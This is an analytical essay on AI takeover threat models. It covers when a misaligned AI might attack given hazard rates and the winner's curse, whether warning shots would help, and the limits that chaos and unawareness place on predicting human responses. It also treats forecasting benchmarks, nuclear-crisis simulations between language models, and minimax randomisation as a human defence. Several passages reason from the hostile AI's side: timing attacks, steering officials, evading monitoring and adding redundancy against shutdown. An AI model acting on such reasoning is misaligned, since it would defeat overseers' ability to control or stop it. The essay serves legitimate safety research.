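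Governments worried about this when Schelling was writing. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of his model, recounts that by October 1957 the American air force was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. The following April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how American bombers launched by mistake could meet Soviet bombers over the Arctic, and each fleet could believe the other was attacking.

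People who feared a takeover might likewise set their monitors to react to weaker signs and shut down more AIs on suspicion. This would raise the hazard for a hostile AI, and one that noticed should attack sooner, as the Turkish coup plotters of 2016 did when they feared discovery. In the earlier example, an AI with a hazard of 0.1 would plan to wait until month 9. If the hazard jumped to 0.5 in month 4, it should attack immediately, with a 25% chance of success. People may be better off facing an earlier attack by a weaker AI, if they are ready for it.

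Schelling's players prefer peace to victory, which may not be true of a misaligned AI. Even if the AI prefers victory, peace can hold if surprise attacks are unreliable enough. Suppose peace is worth 1, victory is worth 2, and a failed attack is worth nothing. If surprise works only 30% of the time, attacking an opponent who plans to hold back is worth 0.6, which is less than peace. Schelling concludes that a player can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to surprise the other, or even by paying to improve the other's alarm system. An AI in this position would have a reason to accept monitoring it could evade. People could reduce its fear of replacement by promising to store old models instead of deleting them, if the AI believed the promise and cared about being stored.

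### The most optimistic plotter

So far we have assumed a single AI that knows its own chances of success. If there are many hostile AIs, each estimating its own chances, the first to attack will tend to be the most overconfident. Auction theorists call a similar effect the *winner's curse*. When companies bid for an oilfield whose value nobody knows, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it.

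titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, simulated this effect. The title refers to a video of a gamer who charges into battle while his team is still planning. In the first simulation, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for a good chance of victory, say 80%. The right answer is ten years. Their estimates average ten, with a standard deviation of two, so most are roughly correct. But the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, because the most optimistic AI does not wait for the others.

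A second simulation releases new AIs over five years. Later AIs make more accurate estimates and need less preparation, with the time required falling from ten years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early, because the early AIs made poor estimates and had a head start on the more accurate ones.

The AIs benefit only a little from being fewer. With ten AIs in the first simulation, the first attack usually came after about 7.5 years. If each AI is as likely to attack too early as too late, the chance that all of them wait long enough is one in eight for three AIs and less than one in a thousand for ten.

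These figures depend on the AIs making independent mistakes. Models trained on similar data by similar methods would probably share many of their errors, so a thousand of them might amount to only a few independent estimates. If they all underestimated their strength, they would all wait. titotal also simulates only the timing of attacks, not their results, so the simulation doesn't show that an early attack would fail.

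An AI that understood the winner's curse could allow for it by requiring a higher estimated chance of success before acting, just as experienced bidders lower their bids. titotal replies that not every AI would be so careful. One that expected to be discovered or replaced might accept terrible odds. Under the waiting rule, too, an AI should accept such odds when the hazard is high. A careful AI would also have to worry about careless ones, because a failed attack by one could lead people to restrict them all. The AIs might agree to wait, or stop the reckless ones themselves, but titotal thinks such an arrangement would be hard to keep and that people might notice it.

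titotal did find a case in which the AIs win. He spread the releases over 50 years and let the necessary preparation fall from 100 years to one. The early AIs, even with optimistic estimates, were then still preparing when accurate and fast successors arrived. When he shortened the initial preparation from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. The AIs do best when capabilities improve quickly and the early errors are not too large.

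He also accepts that his argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once, though he thinks this very unlikely. His examples of AIs that misjudge their own abilities are dated, because they come from early versions of ChatGPT, which were far weaker than current models. But his argument needs only a few AIs among many to make this mistake. Faster progress weakens the argument by producing AIs capable of plotting sooner, but also strengthens it by shortening the time before each model is replaced.

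Good safeguards could change which attempts people see. If developers stopped every attempt by weak models, the first attack to get through would come from a strong model and be more likely to succeed. The stopped attempts would still be warnings, provided somebody recognised them as such.

### Whether a warning would help

"Superintelligences don't give warning shots", Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI able to kill everyone would not make the mistake of revealing itself in a clumsy attack that left people time to shut it down, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI.

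titotal could accept most of this. He expects early attacks to come from weak AIs too, and his hope is that people will respond by never building the strong one. The waiting rule also limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can claim. Even an AI that never miscalculates should attack at poor odds if the hazard is high enough, so intelligence alone does not rule out a failed attempt. They need the AI to be so strong that its chance of success is near certain from the start, or so well hidden and protected that it can afford to wait.

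The larger disagreement is about how people would react. titotal points to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of tighter airport security, and to Chernobyl, which held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. He thinks an AI that deliberately killed people would provoke at least as strong a reaction. Even an accident might be enough, such as a military drone bombing paintball players it mistook for soldiers.

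Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a minor AI catastrophe could provoke a harsh response, citing the same attacks as a precedent. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq, and they used the attacks as an excuse. Politicians might likewise use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if officials had prepared for it beforehand. Without such preparation, Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from a warning. They point out that COVID-19, whether or not it came from a laboratory, gave governments an obvious reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, yet most of that research continued. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. People could conclude only that AI should be kept out of the wrong hands, and overlook the possibility of AIs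 with hostile aims of their own.

People can also get used to warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Each new incident may look only slightly worse than the last, so none seems to call for a drastic response. They contrast AI companies with NASA, whose engineers could trace the probable causes of the fatal Apollo 1 fire and redesign the spacecraft. They argue that when a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

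The incidents of 2026 fit neither account perfectly. UK AISI tightened its cyber tests after the Mythos 5 attack, and OpenAI gave up a major release on safety grounds. Both responses went beyond the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2025. But they concerned only one institute's tests and one company's model, and no deaths or great losses had forced anyone to choose between AI's benefits and its risks. They would therefore give an AI little evidence for predicting how people would respond to a real attack.

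## Chaos and the limits of predicting human responses

An AI that is choosing when to act has to estimate how people will respond. According to premise 5 of the counter-reply, it could foresee their responses well enough to succeed. Even with a complete list of what people might do, from cutting the power to passing an emergency law, it would still have to work out which they will do, and when. Some researchers argue that no amount of intelligence would make this possible far in advance, because parts of human behaviour are chaotic.

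### How precision buys time

A system is *chaotic* if small errors in what you know about it grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example, as Heninger and Johnson explain in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). Computer simulations forecast it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages for the same place. The *prediction horizon* is the time at which forecasts become no better than a simple average.

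The horizon follows from the rate at which errors grow. Let *ε* be the error in your first measurement and λ the growth rate, so that the error after time *t* is *ε*e^(λ*t*). Your forecast stops being useful when this reaches the largest error you can tolerate, *D*. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*D*/*ε*)/λ

In a chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to *t*. By contrast, making a clock ten times more accurate multiplies the time it stays reliable by ten. A clock that gains a second a day stays within a minute of the right time for 60 days, while one that gains a tenth of a second a day does so for 600 days.

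Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 cm. If the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*, the ball hits a disk at a different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least *d*/*R*. The ball's new direction is off by twice that angle. When the ball reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, or at least 5*d*.

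The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk could miss it. By the same formula, a player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and making the aim a million times more precise raises that to only about 12.

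Heninger argues that nobody can do much better than this. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's position more precisely without making its speed less certain, which makes the forecast fail after a similar number of bounces. He accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precise machinery might predict eight bounces when people could not. But thinking harder about the geometry would not help, because the geometry is already simple.

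### From neurons to decisions

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the same reasoning to people. It discusses stories in which an AI says something to you that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI possessing factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because the plan would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. It also acknowledges that few people's worries about AI rest on them.

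Brains may be chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. When they do, errors typically grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. The formula gives a slightly longer limit if errors grow by that factor every half-second, since a copy accurate to one part in a million would then be useful for about seven seconds. That is still too short for an AI to use the copy to predict what a regulator will do next month.

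An AI therefore could not reliably manipulate you by simulating your brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked. Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and compare persuading people to trying to talk a dog out of a bone. AI Impacts suggests checking this by looking at how well the most skilled human brainwashers have done, but has not done so.

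The step from neurons to decisions is the weakest part of this argument. An engineer's colleagues can predict that she will come to work on Monday morning, even though nobody can predict how her neurons will fire. AI Impacts offers three qualifications. The parts of the brain that govern a behaviour may not be chaotic. Even if they are chaotic, the behaviour may still have stable statistics, as the climate does despite chaotic weather. And people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains are alike. An AI with a very different internal structure might be worse at this, although language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing.

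Heninger and Johnson say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether atom-sized uncertainties ever grow large enough to affect what people do. They think it likely that some important aspects of behaviour are unpredictable in principle. They also point out that in some chaotic systems, even the averages drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Public opinion after an unprecedented attack by an AI might behave like this, and the AI would have no earlier attacks from which to learn the averages.

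Chaos probably matters most when a decision is close or its exact timing is important. For example, the hour at which the London Metal Exchange cancelled its nickel trades depended partly on when its chief executive woke up.

### Whether intelligence pays less over long horizons

Barak and Edelman argue, without relying on how brains work, that planning further ahead requires predictions that at first take more skill and then become impossible for everyone. Beyond that point, even the most sophisticated forecaster can do no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence is therefore most useful at medium range. They quote similar advice from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tells forecasters not to waste effort on questions that are either very easy or hopelessly obscure.

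Their evidence comes from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Barak and Edelman compare the average scores of men who later entered various elite occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean (approx.) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
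| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They consider whether companies are choosing the wrong people, but find this implausible when so much money is at stake.

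The figures have other possible explanations. AI Impacts suggests that a chief executive also needs qualities such as charisma, and that companies may have to trade one quality for another. In the table, heads of large companies score higher than heads of small ones. This counts against Barak and Edelman's argument, because heads of large companies presumably plan further ahead and have to deal with more people. The comparison also covers a narrow range of human ability, so it provides little evidence about an AI far outside that range.

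AI Impacts also corrects the theory. The best rule of thumb for a chaotic system can be very difficult to find, so the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall as the horizon lengthens, though the benefit of each further gain in intelligence does. AI Impacts accepts that this may make an AI's advantage smaller than people expect, but thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People do badly at many tasks that are not inherently unpredictable.

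One of Barak and Edelman's readers objected that they would have to show that no long-range plan could work, because an AI needs only one that does. This is correct, but the AI must also recognise in advance which plan will work, and that requires the kind of forecast in dispute.

### Planning without exact prediction

Critics say that the argument from chaos proves too much, because it would also rule out long-range planning by humans, who have planned voyages to the Moon. People succeed in a chaotic world by finding its regular parts and basing their plans on those. Showing that an AI could do no better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and the pinball calculation has no bearing on that. An AI could also have an advantage within the prediction horizon. If it could forecast a market eight days ahead and people only four, it would often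 beat them.

This is a strong reply to the claim that chaos makes a superior planner impossible. It gives less support to premise 5, which requires the AI to foresee human responses well enough in absolute terms. An AI could forecast twice as well as any government and still be wrong about the one response that defeats it.

Critics also reply that a planner can control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. Heninger points out that skilled pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the disks. Even among the disks, control would be far easier than prediction if the player could nudge the ball back towards its intended path after every bounce. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so nudges accurate to 4 mm would keep the error below 2 cm indefinitely. Without nudges, the player would lose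 track of the ball after 12 bounces, even after launching it with atomic precision.

An AI might steer people in the same way, by watching how officials react to what it tells them and adjusting its next message. But this works only while it stays in contact with them. AI Impacts makes the same point about controlling the weather by seeding clouds, which would need new adjustments every day. Each adjustment also gives people another chance to catch an AI that is hiding its aims. Unlike a pinball, people can notice that they are being steered and correct for it. Many ways of changing the rules also cut off contact. If an official stops reading the AI's reports or an engineer disconnects it from the network, the AI can no longer correct its errors and must rely on its earlier predictions.

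A third way to plan is to rely on totals. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 30% chance of joining a protest, independently of the others. Nobody can say whether a particular person will go, but turnout will almost certainly be between 250 and 350. The forecast becomes much worse if people influence one another or react to the same news. If a news report could raise everyone's chance to 60% or lower it to 10%, turnout might be about 600 or about 100, and a planner would have to predict the report to know which.

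### A government, a company and one engineer

How much an AI has to foresee depends on whose response it is trying to pre-empt. Governments usually act slowly and in public. A planner can read a bill months before the vote, and it only needs to predict whether the bill will pass, not how each member will vote. In an emergency, though, a few officials may decide within hours, so the planner has to predict what each of them will do.

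A company has fewer people to predict, and its financial interests are easier to see. A planner that knew how much a company would lose by withdrawing a product might expect it to hesitate. This would often be a good guess, but it would have been wrong about OpenAI, which decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds.

A single engineer is harder to predict than either, but there are fewer things she can do. An AI that had made itself independent of the machine she controls would not need to know whether she would switch that machine off. Without that independence, it would have to account for everyone in her position. If 100 engineers each have a 1% chance of acting, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. The AI could know this figure exactly without knowing who would act or when. It could use the figure to decide how much redundancy it needed, but not to stop the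 right person in time.

Forecasts of people's lives show a similar gap between individuals and groups. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth, and 160 teams used thousands of facts about each family to predict how it was doing when the child was 15. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in outcomes such as eviction. These entries barely improved on a simple model that used four facts. The result is old, and it does not show whether the missing information was unknowable or just not collected.

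Average reactions are much easier to predict. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones (1 would be perfect). Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so an AI might already be good at predicting which message would calm the public on average, but it could not use the same forecast to predict how one sceptical official would react.

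### AI against the best human forecasters

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This prediction bears directly on premise 5. In the passage that Alexander quotes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), they argue that chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be, and that humans are already close to that limit. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

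*Superforecasters* are people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it occurs. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters led the best models of late 2025 by 0.017 points, about a year's progress for the models at the current rate. The institute expected the models to catch up in November 2026.

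In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. Only three months earlier, superforecasters had led on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

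Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute lists this among its own caveats, since it has to estimate statistically how the humans would have done on newer questions. Another weakness is that a forecaster could score well on the market questions largely by copying the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, and Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of its 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest.

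Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner test in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events in the following months. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human lead? |
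|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that humans took six of the top ten individual places in the summer, down from nine in the spring, and that four of the professionals beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

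AI systems have therefore caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands. But the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year, and the results don't yet show whether they will stop at the human level. If they level off there over the next year or two, that will be good evidence that nobody can forecast such events much better.

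Even when AI forecasters are no more accurate than humans, they are faster and cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that an AI system produced in five minutes from 212 sources, whereas a team of superforecasters would have needed weeks and thousands of dollars. One founder told him that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander thinks such profits come largely from making many small bets that people have no time to look for. A hostile AI could likewise keep up-to-date forecasts on thousands of officials, engineers and companies, even if none was better than a good human's.

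Forecasters have done unusually badly at predicting AI progress, the field that would matter most here. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, but AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Alexander had also asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI down, with checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He did not believe them because he thought the question was too unlike the ones on which the systems had proved themselves. An AI planning around human responses would have to decide whether to trust forecasts like these about itself.

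### Forecasting the effect of one's own actions

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but a planner has to predict what people will do *if* it acts in a certain way. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were improving gradually but were still behind the best superforecasters.

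Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose an AI notices that officials who receive reassuring reports about a system rarely intervene. This may be because such reports usually come when nothing is wrong. If the AI sends one while something is visibly wrong, the officials may intervene anyway. The AI needs a causal forecast of what sending the report would change if everything else stayed the same.

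Causal forecasts are hard to test in real life because nobody can run the same month twice. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. The results should show how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, at least in a world much simpler than the real one.

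### Predicting an opponent in a crisis

A simulation of nuclear crises comes closer to the problem in premise 5, because both sides tried to anticipate and outmanoeuvre each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

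The models chose from 30 described actions. Payne gave each action a number the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and used these numbers to measure how far off the predictions were.

| Model | Average error (points) | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
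| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Most predictions were close, but the last column matters more for a planner that has to survive every turn. An underestimate of 200 points is more than the difference between ordinary military operations and threatening gestures with nuclear weapons. If a model makes such an error on 6% of turns, independently each time, it has a 52% chance of making at least one in a 12-turn game.

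The worst errors came in games with a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four games it played against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. Its opponents had seen it bluff and hold back, and they kept predicting restraint after its situation had changed.

In one of these games, Claude held a large lead with one turn left after the current one. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance, but predicted only a demonstration of nuclear force. GPT-5.2 instead threatened an all-out strike and won. In another game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's history of empty threats might hide a real attack, but then forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning,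 and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war. The accident made the surprise worse, but Gemini had identified the danger and failed to act on it.

Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The models are also older than the best current ones, which might have avoided some of these mistakes. But even if it reasoned better, a hostile AI would have few examples of how people behave when they believe their next decision is their last.

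People might also be harder to predict than the models in Payne's games. No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions would have allowed one. Human leaders sometimes back down or offer a deal, and they aren't limited to a fixed list of actions.

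## Responses that nobody has thought of, and responses chosen at random

In Payne's nuclear games, the models on both sides chose from the same list of 30 actions. A misaligned AI planning against real people would have to list the possible human responses itself. If it left out the response that defeated it, it could forecast everything else correctly and still lose, even if human behaviour were not chaotic.

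### The third concert

Economists call this gap *unawareness*. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A trader who has never considered that an exchange can cancel her trades is unaware of the possibility, while one who sees a 1% chance of it is uncertain. Awareness is symmetrical, since anyone who can think of an exchange cancelling trades can also think of it letting them stand. A denial can therefore make people aware of a possibility as easily as a threat can. For example, if an AI assured its overseers that it would never copy itself to another company's computers, they might think of checking for this when they hadn't before.

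*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) uses a small game to show how overlooking one action can ruin a plan. Two friends, here called Anna and Ben, each choose a concert without knowing the other's choice. Anna prefers Bach to Stravinsky and Ben prefers Stravinsky to Bach, but each would rather attend either of these concerts with the other than attend either alone. Ben's favourite is a third concert, of Mozart. The first number in each cell is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's.

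| | Ben: Bach | Ben: Stravinsky | Ben: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Anna: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Anna: Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Suppose Anna has never heard of the Mozart concert and expects Ben at Bach. Going to Bach is then her best plan, worth 3. But Ben does better at Mozart whatever she chooses, so he goes there and she gets nothing. If she had known about it, she would have gone to Mozart too and got 2. More careful reasoning about the two concerts she knew of would not have helped her.

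In the version that Heifetz and his co-authors analyse, Anna knows about the Mozart concert and Ben does not. If she tells him, he will go, and she can get at most 2. If she keeps quiet, she can still hope for 3. They contrast this with a game in which Ben knows about the concert but can reach it only in Anna's car. When she refuses to lend the car, Ben can work out why. She has given up a payoff of 2, so she must be expecting 3, which means she is going to the Bach concert, and he should follow her. In the first game, he can infer nothing from her silence because he does not know about the Mozart concert. An AI would likewise give people a clue to its plans by blocking a response they already knew about, but not by leaving them unaware of one.

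Being unaware of something also differs from giving it a probability of zero. In another of their examples, a decision-maker chooses between two policies after hearing from an expert, who knows which policy suits the circumstances. Both lose 1 if the wrong policy is chosen, and the expert loses another 10 for giving a false report. The decision-maker is sure that the circumstances favour the first policy, but the expert recommends the second. A decision-maker who had considered other circumstances but given them a probability of zero now reconsiders, because a sensible expert would not accept a loss of 10 to lie. One who had never conceived of them decides that the expert has behaved irrationally, and keeps to the first policy. Similarly, a planner that has never conceived of the response that will defeat it could see people preparing that response and conclude that they are making a mistake.

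We can't tell from this which side would have more gaps in its awareness. A superior planner would presumably conceive of far more possibilities than people do, and might gain more from their unawareness than it lost from its own. But noticing an opponent's gaps can make a planner overconfident. Schipper describes a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take off $20, and the buyer knows of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, but each knows that the other is missing something. At $100, the owner believes he is selling shares worth $80 or $100, while the buyer believes she is getting shares worth $100 or $120. Each can explain the other's willingness to trade as ignorance, so neither has a reason to look for gaps in their own awareness.

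An AI's moves would also change what people are aware of. Schipper (2023), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, notes that one common way of solving such games lets a player reveal an action that would be disastrous for her, as long as she believes her opponent will not take it. A stricter method requires players to be cautious and rules out such gambles. An AI that attacked openly would almost inevitably prompt people to think of responses they had never needed before.

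### Discoveries that nobody has made

Some responses are missing from every list because nobody has invented them yet. The philosopher Karl Popper used this fact in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories, such as Marxism, that he read as predicting the course of history. According to an article in Mises Wire, he argued that the growth of knowledge influences human history and that nobody can predict this growth by rational methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

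The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Popper argued for it on the grounds that predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. If you could write down today the theory you will find next year, you would already have found it. He applied this to human scientists, calculating machines, and whole societies whose members try to predict one another.

The pessimists can reply that this limits what a predictor can know about its own future discoveries, not about other people's. A teacher often knows what her pupils will work out next week, and a superior planner might likewise already know what human scientists have yet to discover.

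The reply works best for science, where a discovery is the same whoever makes it. A planner that knew of a flaw in its own hardware could fix it before people found it. But many rule-changing moves are not discoveries of this kind. COMEX needed a willing committee, not new knowledge, to ban new positions in silver, and the Hunts could not have used physics or mathematics to predict when the committee would act. The planner's advantage also shrinks if people invent responses with the help of AIs that are nearly as capable as the hostile one. They may find things it has not found, and Popper's argument then applies to all of them together.

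Popper did not claim that social prediction is impossible, and his argument is compatible with vague forecasts. An AI could be confident that people would devise a new way to detect it within five years without knowing what that method would be. How useful that forecast would be depends on whether the AI can prepare for a method it cannot describe.

### Leaving room for the unknown

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) models a player who suspects that her opponent can do something she has not thought of. She adds an unnamed "virtual move" to her picture of the game and guesses the payoffs that would follow. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to how chess programs search a certain number of moves ahead and then estimate the value of the position instead of playing it out.

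Suppose an AI has a list of ways people might respond, and two plans, one bold and one sturdy. The bold plan succeeds 90% of the time against listed responses and never against unlisted ones. The sturdy plan succeeds 70% of the time against listed responses and 60% against unlisted ones. If *u* is the chance that people come up with an unlisted response, the bold plan succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − *u*) and the sturdy one with probability 0.7 − 0.1*u*. The sturdy plan is more likely to succeed whenever *u* is above 25%.

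The AI can make this choice without naming any unlisted response, but it needs a value for *u*. An insurer can estimate *u* from how often past events surprised it, but an AI planning the first takeover attempt in history would have no such record. It would also have to guess how well the sturdy plan would hold up against something it could not describe. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country which suspects its enemy of having an unknown technology may make peace overtures, and that a player may put off a decision in the hope of learning about more moves. An AI that took its own unawareness seriously might also make peace overtures or delay.

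A superior AI planner could also plan around its own needs instead of around what people might do. An AI that runs on electricity could lose its supply to a storm, a court order, a strike or a method that nobody has invented, and a spare generator protects it against all of them. The AI needs far fewer things than there are ways to take them away, and it can study its needs without hurry. Pessimists therefore have a good answer to the claim that any planner must fail because the list of possible responses is open-ended.

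A planner cannot always protect itself by safeguarding what it needs, because some needs are easy to miss until they go unmet. Elliott needed its nickel trades to remain valid after the other side had agreed to them, and seems to have taken this for granted. Other needs, such as people's belief in the planner's reports, have no backup. Every safeguard also takes resources, which matters a lot when people can choose among several ways to attack.

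### Holmes, Moriarty and the minimax theorem

A planner can know every possible response and still not know which one people will choose. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this in the 1920s and 1930s with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London towards Dover to catch a boat to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty sees him leave and can hire a faster train. If Holmes expects Moriarty to be waiting in Dover, he should get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. But Moriarty may expect this and stop at Canterbury himself, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern concluded that perfect foresight on both sides is contradictory, because if each man foresaw the other's choice, one of them would have a reason to change his own.

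If only Moriarty has perfect foresight, the contradiction disappears and he catches Holmes every time. Under Premise 5, the AI is in roughly this position. Holmes's best defence is to make a choice that even he cannot predict, for instance by tossing a coin.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this defence has a definite value, *v*, in any contest where two players each have a finite list of moves and one gains exactly what the other loses. Under this *minimax theorem*, one player can choose among their moves with fixed probabilities that secure an average of at least *v*, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can likewise choose probabilities that hold the first player's average to at most *v*. Either player can announce these probabilities without losing anything, provided the result of each draw stays secret.

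*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944) applied this to the story. It gave Moriarty 100 for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escaped to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on to Dover. Holmes should then get off at Canterbury with probability 60%. Moriarty averages 40 whichever station he picks, so he gains nothing from understanding Holmes perfectly. But if both men play their best probabilities, Moriarty still catches Holmes 48% of the time.

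### Two responses and one guard

The same method measures how much randomness could protect people from a superior planner. Suppose they have time for one response to a hostile AI. Response A works 60% of the time and response B works 20%, if the AI has not guarded against the one they choose. The AI can guard against only one of them, and a guarded response always fails.

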